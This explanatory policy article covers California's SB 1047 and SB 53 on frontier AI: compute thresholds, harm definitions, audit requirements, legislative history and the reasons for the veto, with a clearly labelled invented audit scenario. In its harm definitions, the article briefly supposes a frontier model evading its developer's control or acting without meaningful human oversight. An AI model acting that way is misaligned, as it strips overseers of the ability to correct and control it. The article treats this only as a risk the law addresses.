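# California's Third-Party Audit Mandate for Frontier AI: From SB 1047 to the Transparency Law SB 53

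## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and what is an audit of an AI developer?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills about the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. ("SB" stands for Senate Bill and "AB" for Assembly Bill, after the house of the Legislature where the bill began.) SB 1047 passed the Legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers to take a range of safety measures and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had done so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 included an audit requirement for some weeks in the summer of 2025, but the version he signed does not.

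### Which models the bills cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A law needs something easier to measure than capability, so both bills use the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer's machines perform while training the model. The threshold is 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also had rules for operators of large computing clusters, defined as those able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that minimum speed would need a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs fall short of theoretical speed and take longer.

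The two bills apply the 10^26-operation threshold differently. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no cost test. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer adds up the computing for the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and bears the heaviest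 duties.

Computing power is only an indirect measure of risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to count a model as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They reason that capabilities track risk more closely than computing power does. That is probably right, but a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, while it can't know benchmark scores until afterwards. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

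### Which harms they aim at

Both bills concern rare and very large harms. They do not use the same definition, and the terms are not interchangeable.

SB 1047's term was "critical harm". It covered:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- harm on that same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
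- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The Legislature put no number on "mass casualties".

SB 53's term is "catastrophic risk". It means the risk, which must be both foreseeable and material, that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with one of the weapons above, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires a risk to meet both conditions.

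SB 1047 covered a criminal who follows a model's precise instructions to knock out a power grid himself, if the attack does enough damage. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so its wording seems to exclude that case. However, SB 53 separately lists a model that evades its developer's control, which was not among SB 1047's critical harms. Both bills exclude harm from information that people can already find elsewhere, such as in a public textbook.

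The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk in their safety plans and reports. SB 53 has no general ban on releasing a risky model.

### Publishing, auditing, rerunning, judging

Suppose a developer announces that, before releasing a new model, it tested whether the model would help someone make biological weapons and found that any help it gave was too minor to worry about. Someone who doubts this could ask for several quite different checks, and people tend to call all of them audits.

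The least demanding is publication, in which the company states the claim publicly in writing. SB 53 relies mostly on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A materially false statement breaks the law, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A lie about the biology test therefore carries a legal risk, but the reader of the summary still cannot see how many questions the testers asked, which version of the model they used, or whether they ran the test several times and reported only the best result.

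Brundage and colleagues raise this objection to relying on public information, which they say rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing everything would not be a good remedy either, because a detailed account of where a model succeeds and fails at weapons biology would help people who want to build such weapons. Developers already withhold some of these details for that reason. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it. This description assigns the checking to the state and does not include a hired auditor.

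An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. For example, a developer's written plan might commit it to test every new model with the safety filters off, have biologists grade the answers, and hold back the release if the score passes a set threshold. The auditor asks for the unredacted plan, the test logs, the graders' notes and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. These might show that staff tested an earlier version of the model, or finished testing two days after the release. The auditor can discover either problem without querying the model or knowing much virology, but needs access to the company's documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues call this work verification, the activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. How far to rely on the result depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. An auditor who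 sees only what the company provides will catch carelessness more easily than deliberate deception.

In a rerun, someone other than the developer puts the same questions to the same model and compares the scores. This can catch errors that a review of the paperwork would miss, such as a grading script that counted dangerous answers as refusals. It requires the test materials and access to the model, often in the form it had before the developer added safeguards. A rerun is one kind of model evaluation, and an outsider may also bring a new test of its own. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. This is decent evidence that outside testing finds problems, but it doesn't show whether companies follow their own safety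 plans. Checking that requires a different sort of access.

SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", but it would not have required anyone to repeat the tests. The early July 2025 version of SB 53 had a weaker requirement that developers state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

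A developer can pass all of these checks without anyone having settled whether its model is safe enough. Suppose the model doubles a novice's chance of completing one difficult laboratory step, from 5% to 10%. The developer publishes the figure, an auditor confirms that the staff followed the plan, and a rerun gives the same number. Somebody still has to decide whether 10% is acceptable. The test may also have been too easy or covered the wrong step. Answering these questions requires a standard of tolerable risk, which an auditor cannot simply invent. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditing depends on meaningful safety standards.

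Under both bills, the developer makes this judgement first. SB 1047 would have limited the developer's discretion by letting the Attorney General sue over an unreasonable risk. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered, among other things, whether the developer's safety plan was worse than those of companies with comparable models. Under SB 53, each large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

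SB 1047's audit was a compliance audit. The auditor would have examined whether the developer had met its duties under the bill, and would not have had to rerun the biology test. But those duties included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor reporting on compliance with all of them could hardly have avoided forming some view on whether the developer had good grounds for thinking its model safe. SB 53 briefly included a narrower audit clause, under which an auditor would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety plan.

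"Frontier AI auditing", as Brundage and colleagues use the term, is broader than either, since it includes both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards. An argument for this kind of auditing therefore does not necessarily support SB 1047's version. Their definitions are useful, although several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that test AI models and would stand to gain from a mandate, including METR and Apollo Research.

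### How a California bill changes on its way to the governor

A bill's text can change until both houses have agreed on it. Committees in each house hold hearings, their staff write analyses, and members propose amendments. Each round of amendments produces a new version that replaces the last, so a clause added in one committee can be removed before the final vote. SB 1047 went through ten rounds, five in each house, according to the list of versions in LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

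Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), Senate committees twice recommended the bill with changes, and the full Senate approved it 37 to 0 on 28 May. The bill then went to the Assembly. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the 16 July hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, committee staff proposed requiring annual third-party audits from 2030. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that this requirement appeared in one version of the bill and was struck out of the next. When the bill returned to the committee on 11 September, a second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) listed the removal of the audits first among the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

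The Assembly passed this narrower text on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate had to vote again to accept the Assembly's changes. The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and returned it to the Senate, where it began. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as still pending in its last entry for the bill.

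### Dates

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026) reported. The state took up outside checks on AI again that year. In September Newsom signed SB 813, on organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive and MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) covered the signing. In December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee in 2025, introduced AB 1. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

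| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly, then the Senate, passes SB 1047 with an annual audit |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | The Working Group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report |
| July 2025 | An Assembly committee adds an audit clause to SB 53, to start in 2030 |
| September 2025 | Amendments remove the audit clause |
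| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 7 December 2026 | Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1, the ASSURE Act |

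## What exactly would SB 1047's annual audit have required?

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had met the safety duties in one section of the bill. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to its unredacted files and publish the audit report with limited redactions. A report that found violations would not have blocked a release or triggered a fine on its own, but it would have given the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit.

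The audit clause takes up about a page of the California Legislature's final text. It is quite specific about the report and what happens to it afterwards, but much vaguer about the auditor. The bill does not define "auditor", though it defines fifteen other terms, including "person" and "model weight".

### Hiring the auditor

The audit requirement had no revenue test. The bill defined a developer as whoever performs the initial training of a covered model, so a company that had trained one without releasing it seems to have needed an audit too. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model past the bill's fine-tuning threshold would also have counted as a developer and needed its own audit. The duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, and no part of the law would have applied where federal law overrode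 it.

When the Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill in June 2024, its staff estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify as covered models. The committee's analysis treated covered models as systems that did not yet exist. On that estimate, no company would yet have needed an audit.

The developer would have chosen its own auditor, without needing approval from any state body. The bill uses the word "retain", which normally means to hire and pay, although the text does not mention fees. A developer could have kept the same firm indefinitely or dropped it after a critical report.

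The auditor would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not define, and any regulations from the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps). The clause mistakenly cites the subdivision on computing thresholds as the source of those regulations, but a court would probably have disregarded the error.

### The report and who could read it

The developer would have had to give the auditor unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit, so it could not have handed over only the redacted public version of its safety plan. "Materials" most naturally means documents and data, and the clause does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff.

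The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply;
- any non-compliance the auditor identified, and any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance processes;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had designated and empowered senior staff to ensure compliance;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

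The item on internal controls covers "empowerment", so an auditor would have had to report it if a company had appointed a head of safety with no power to delay a launch.

Separately from the audit, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the company first using or releasing a model, and every year after that. The statement would have had to explain how the officer had verified compliance and give contact details for any third parties the officer had relied on. The Attorney General could then have compared the company's account of its conduct with the auditor's.

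The developer had to publish the audit report "conspicuously" and send the same redacted copy to the Attorney General. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The Attorney General could get the unredacted report on request, and that copy was exempt from California's public records law. The developer had to keep the full report for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. The auditor had no duty to send the state anything directly.

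An auditor could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from an auditor who did so, or who intentionally or recklessly broke the clause's other rules or GovOps's regulations, but not for honest mistakes. The intended penalties were apparently up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. The drafting is careless here too. The penalty provision cites the paragraph on publishing the report where it evidently means the one on misrepresentation, and it ties the $50,000 figure to a different section, about computing clusters. An auditor who lied would still have been liable under the wording on intentional violations, but the amount due for a first offence was open to argument.

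A developer that skipped its audit was less exposed to civil penalties than an auditor that acted recklessly. The developer faced them only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise the Attorney General could ask a court for an order to comply, legal costs and any other relief the court thought appropriate. The earlier version of 3 July 2024, which LegiScan reproduces, allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation, even if no one had been harmed.

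### What the auditor had to check

The audit would have covered "the requirements of this section", meaning the section with the developer's safety and reporting duties. The auditor would not have had to examine the whistleblower protections or the rules for computing clusters, because they were in other sections.

Each of the main duties mixes facts that an auditor could establish from records with questions that call for judgement:

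| Duty | What records could show | What called for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Whether it existed before training began, whether staff followed it, whether the developer reviewed it every year | Whether following it would amount to reasonable care |
| Cybersecurity | Which controls the developer had installed, who had access | Whether they were "appropriate in light of the risks", including from highly skilled attackers |
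| Full shutdown | Whether the developer could stop training and every copy it controlled | Whether it could do so promptly enough |
| Risk assessment | Whether testing came before first use, whether the records would let someone repeat it | Whether the tests could have detected the danger |
| Safeguards | Which ones were running on the release date | Whether they were appropriate |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | The date of first use, the evidence that managers had at the time | Whether the remaining risk was unreasonable |
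| Incident reports | Whether the developer reported within 72 hours of learning of the incident | Whether the event had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm |

The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. This would have made the factual checks much easier. A protocol full of promises to consider risks carefully would itself have broken the law, and the auditor could have reported that violation without examining any test logs.

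Judgements, such as whether a developer took "reasonable care", are harder to audit. Under the bill, courts would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. An auditor with good access could say a lot about whether the developer followed its protocol, but would find it harder to compare that protocol with other companies', because the auditor would normally see only redacted versions of those.

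The ban on risky releases had no reasonable-care qualification, so a developer could have been careful throughout and still have broken it if the model in fact posed an unreasonable risk. The ban also covered internal use for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so it would have applied to the company's own engineers using the model to write code. The audit report had to assess the developer's "steps to comply" and list any violations the auditor identified. A cautious auditor could therefore have avoided the hardest question, whether the risk was unreasonable, by describing the steps at length and identifying no violation of the ban. It is unclear whether that would have satisfied the clause, but I expect many auditors would have tried it.

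### How the clause changed between February and August 2024

The bill began without an audit mandate. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text Wiener introduced on 7 February, would have required developers to ensure that staff followed the safety protocol, including by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". This applied only to developers that could not make a "positive safety determination", a sworn finding that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited outside bodies for three years at a time to certify that developers met its standards, but no developer would have had to use them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence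 Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes much the same arrangement.

The Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill in June to make auditing compulsory. Starting on 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This requirement was much stronger than the one the Legislature eventually passed, because it would have prevented developers without a certificate from launching. According to the committee's analysis, the amendments also removed the exemption for developers that had certified their own models as harmless, so the audit rule would have applied to every covered model.

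The certificate entered the bill's text on 20 June and had been removed by 3 July. The July version on LegiScan replaced it with an annual audit, still starting in 2028, and introduced the four-part report that remained in the final text. It also dropped accreditation and left the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on how to audit. The developer would have sent the Division its latest audit report with an annual certification signed by an officer under penalty of perjury. The July version did not require the audit report to be published and included no penalties specifically for auditors.

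Amendments in August removed the Division from the bill and directed the audit report to the Attorney General. They also added the audit clause's rules on publication, access, record-keeping and penalties for auditors. Tech Policy Press, which tracked the bill, reports that the amendments were agreed on 15 August and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.

The start date also moved up from 2028 to 2026. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the 22 August text already had the 2026 date and the same audit clause as the final bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave 2028 on 19 August. Lawmakers amended the bill that day, so the article may have relied on the older text. FastDemocracy records the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

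The start date probably moved earlier because the state no longer had to build an accreditation scheme first. But the state still had to write audit rules, and the new date left no time for that.

### The Board of Frontier Models and the missing rules

The privacy committee proposed the Board of Frontier Models in June 2024 to supervise the Frontier Model Division. The Division would have accredited auditors and adjusted the computing thresholds, thereby deciding whom the bill covered and how strictly it applied. The committee wanted people with different perspectives to oversee those decisions, and gave the Board five members.

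The final bill dropped the Division but kept the Board and enlarged it to nine members. The Governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two other members. The bill barred Board members from taking instructions from others or holding a financial interest in an entity the Board regulated, but it set no comparable conditions for auditors.

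GovOps would have written the audit rules, and the Board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The rules had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits and be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill gave the Board no role in individual audits.

These rules could not have been ready when the audit duty began. The Board's membership started on the same day as the duty, 1 January 2026, and no rule could take effect without the Board. GovOps then had until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules. It might have finished before that deadline, but it had to consult academics, industry and others, and the Governor's five appointees needed Senate confirmation. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives the same two dates. Under the July version,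 the Board would have had two years before audits started in 2028.

The gap may have mattered less than the dates suggest, because the clause required a developer to "retain" an auditor annually but set no deadline for completing the audit. A developer could perhaps have signed a contract in December 2026 and left most of the work until the rules came out. A developer that started promptly would have had only "best practices" to go by, and its auditor would have lacked the state's guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which GovOps had to issue by the same January 2027 deadline.

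### An invented first audit year

Suppose Newsom had signed SB 1047, and a fictional developer called Brackwater had finished training a covered model in December 2025, using computing power worth $150 million at cloud prices. Brackwater's protocol commits it to having biologists test the final version of every model, with the safeguards switched off, before anyone uses the model for other work.

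| 2026 | What happens at Brackwater (invented) |
|---|---|
| January | The audit duty begins. GovOps has issued no audit rules. |
| February | Brackwater hires a firm that it paid for security advice the year before. Nothing in the bill prevents this. |
| March | On 2 March, engineers start writing code with the model, which counts as use. On 30 March, the chief technology officer sends the Attorney General a statement of compliance. |
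| April | On 9 April, the biologists finish testing the final version and find nothing alarming. |
| May | Brackwater releases the model to the public. |
| June | The auditor receives the unredacted protocol, test logs and access records. |
| July | The auditor compares dates. Before 2 March, the biologists had tested only a version from November. |
| August | The auditor finds that Brackwater changed its protocol materially on 10 June and published the update 41 days later. The limit is 30 days. |
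| September | The auditor compares Brackwater's safeguards with those in other developers' published protocols and judges them appropriate. |
| October | Brackwater objects that the November version was almost identical to the final one. The auditor keeps the finding, because the bill requires a developer to implement its protocol "as written". |
| November | The lead auditor signs a report that lists both violations and recommends a mandatory check before first use. |
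| December | Brackwater publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the Attorney General, who asks for the full report. |

The report does not oblige Brackwater to adopt the recommendation or do anything else. To enforce the law, the Attorney General would have to sue and prove the violations in court. Nobody was harmed and the late tests found no danger, so a penalty based on the cost of training would be hard to justify. The court could still order Brackwater to test final versions before using them, and make it pay the state's legal costs.

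But if someone stole access to the model in March and used it to damage a water plant, and the state could show that the missed tests contributed, Brackwater could owe up to 10% of the $150 million, or $15 million, for a first violation and up to $45 million for a later one, plus damages. The audit report would be important evidence, because a court deciding whether Brackwater took reasonable care could consider how closely the company followed its protocol.

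If the officer's statement of 30 March claimed that the biologists had already tested the final version, the audit would contradict it. Under the July 2024 draft, a knowingly false certification could have led to prosecution for perjury. The final bill prohibited false or misleading statements about a protocol only if they also violated another state law.

### What the clause left open

The bill set no qualifications for auditors, such as a licence, technical training or experience with AI. In 2026 an accounting firm, a law firm or a two-person consultancy could therefore have offered audits. The June draft would have dealt with this through accreditation, but the final text gave developers no official way to identify competent firms.

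SB 1047 contained little on auditor independence beyond the words "third-party" and "independent". It did not address auditors that also sold the developer other services, owned its shares or employed its former staff. Brackwater's choice of its own security adviser might have failed a strict reading of "independent", but no rule would have settled the question in the first year. GovOps would have had to cover independence in its regulations and could have banned such arrangements from 2027.

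The clause also did not specify whether an auditor had to test anything. An auditor could have read the developer's test records without running the model. That would have been enough to catch Brackwater's late testing, but not a faulty grading script or a test too easy to detect a dangerous capability. GovOps could arguably have used "effectiveness" to justify requiring some testing, but it would then have had to decide whether "unredacted materials" included the model.

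## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and were audits the reason?

Audits were probably not the reason for the veto. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and ignored how people would use them, and he asked for a law built on better evidence. He did not mention audits. Most of the bill's opponents had also paid little attention to audits, writing mainly about liability, open models and the risk to California's economy. But Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, and Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, criticised the audit requirement in some detail.

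### What opponents objected to

Industry groups opposed SB 1047 before it required audits. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published a coalition's letter opposing the bill, dated 8 May, when certification by an outside auditor was still optional. The coalition argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety.

By September, liability came first among the complaints that the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) sent Newsom for a coalition of business groups. The Chamber compared a model developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine and is automatically liable if somebody does. This overstated the bill, under which liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic (2024) had already answered a similar comparison in a letter of 23 July. It said courts rightly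 don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its machine to plan an attack, because the maker can't realistically prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Opponents had a better case on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The original developer would have stayed responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for training a covered model. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The final bill required reasonable care, not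 a guarantee, but developers would still have had to decide what care was reasonable for a model they could no longer control. Mozilla (2024) joined the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face in asking Wiener to change the bill to protect the open-source community. In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models.

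Lofgren also objected to requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, which critics called a "kill switch". She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off, but anyone who relies on a model running on the developer's servers already takes that risk. Andreessen Horowitz noticed a drafting flaw in the July text, which exempted modified copies outside the developer's control but not unmodified ones. In the vetoed bill, the requirement covered only models that companies "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

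In July, Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The state could have sued a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan, although state agencies had yet to write their guidance and nobody knew which precautions worked best. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company wanted the state to require a plan and punish lies about it, but not to dictate its contents. If a defective plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. This would have given developers room to learn, but a lawsuit after mass casualties comes too late for the victims, and the damages could exceed what a company can pay.

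CalChamber called the bill's computing threshold too broad, but also too narrow because cheaper and more efficient models could cause the same harms unchecked. Andreessen Horowitz warned that the threshold would soon cover many startups, and counted three existing models above the bill's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm had counted the computing used to train models such as Llama 3.1 originally, whereas the bill applied that figure to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The Assembly committee's staff accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless and that models trained with a tenth as much computing might one day be dangerous, so they proposed letting a state body revise the threshold from 2027.

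OpenAI (2024) argued mostly about who should regulate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote on 21 August that federal agencies should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. This was nearly true, because Kwon did not dispute the duties the bill imposed, though he did object to giving state bodies the power to enforce safety plans.

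Other opponents shared his economic worry. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters, which also quoted similar letters from Meta and from more than 130 startup founders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature. CalChamber (2024) pointed to opposition from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Supporters had a good answer to the worry that companies would leave. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, arguing that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders.

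### What the August amendments changed

Anthropic had promised to support SB 1047 if the Legislature made every change the company asked for in July. The Assembly Appropriations Committee made many of them in August, and Anthropic described the result as about halfway between its own version and the original.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though GovOps took over some of its powers |
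| Greatly narrow enforcement before harm | Partly adopted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when a court considers liability | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Adopted |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: a $10 million minimum |
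| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not adopted: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Ask less of developers on reproducible testing | Not adopted: records still had to let third parties repeat the tests |
| Remove the duty of cloud providers to identify large customers | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |

The amended bill also changed the general standard for developers, requiring them to take "reasonable care" where the July text had required safety plans to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks.

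Anthropic's position changed accordingly. It did not support the bill in July, but on 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain. He thought companies like his could manage the burden, and particularly valued the requirement to have a safety plan and be honest about it. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

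The amendments did not change most other opponents' positions. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the business coalition told Assembly members that the amendments addressed matters such as perjury and the timing of training, but not its core concerns. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, praised the new public reporting requirements but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected to regulating model development at all, arguing that the state could instead punish people who misuse models. They also complained that the amendments had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study.

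### The four objections to the audit

In its July list, Anthropic did not ask to remove or weaken the audit, although the bill already required one every year from 2028. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz raised objections about cost, standards, secrecy and vague duties.

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's obligations, including the auditor, expensive and burdensome for startups, but did not estimate the cost of an audit. The Assembly committee's staff had argued in June that the requirements were "not onerous" and applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. When Wiener made the same point about cost, the firm answered that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised more than $100 million. But raising that sum is different from spending it on training a single model. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which was missing from the text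 the firm criticised, further protected smaller companies. Supporters had the better argument on cost, except that the bill had no revenue test, so a company that had spent its investors' money on one very large model would have needed an audit before it earned anything.

The lack of standards was a more serious problem. Andreessen Horowitz argued that without agreed metrics for AI safety, auditors would struggle as much as the companies they examined. Critics made a similar objection to the whole bill. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Consumer Technology Association and SIIA wrote that the measurement of AI risk was still in its infancy (CTA, 2024). Lofgren thought developers could not yet use any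 standard evaluation to determine with confidence whether their models might cause a critical harm.

Wiener answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published detailed draft guidance, and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. That is a fair defence of legislating early, but it leaves open how an auditor should judge whether a test could have detected the danger. The August amendments made this worse by starting audits a year before the state had to issue its audit rules, so the critics were right about standards in the final text, at least for the first year.

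Andreessen Horowitz warned that competitors and criminals could obtain confidential material from audit reports through a public records request. The amendments largely resolved this concern by allowing redactions and exempting the Attorney General's full copy from the public records law. The auditor would still have held sensitive files, which might have been easier to steal from a small firm than from the developer. But the developer would have chosen the auditor and could have set security and confidentiality terms in the contract.

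After the amendments, Anthropic objected that the bill's vague duties could give GovOps indirect influence over safety plans. The agency could give developers only non-binding guidance on their plans, but it could set binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with all the safety duties, including the duty to take "reasonable care". GovOps could therefore have influenced the plans by telling auditors what to look for. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement before harm, and noted that developers would not have had to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but it feared that badly run audits might neglect the core safety questions.

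Anthropic's objection holds even though reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard and Anthropic itself described the bill as clarifying existing law on negligence and other civil wrongs. Courts usually apply that standard after an accident, with evidence of what went wrong, whereas an auditor would have had to apply it in advance, to a kind of disaster that had never happened. But the objection is to the design of this audit, not to auditing itself. In the same letter, Amodei named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable and complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans.

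### The case for signing

Wiener mainly argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, and that the public should not have to rely on unenforceable promises. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice.

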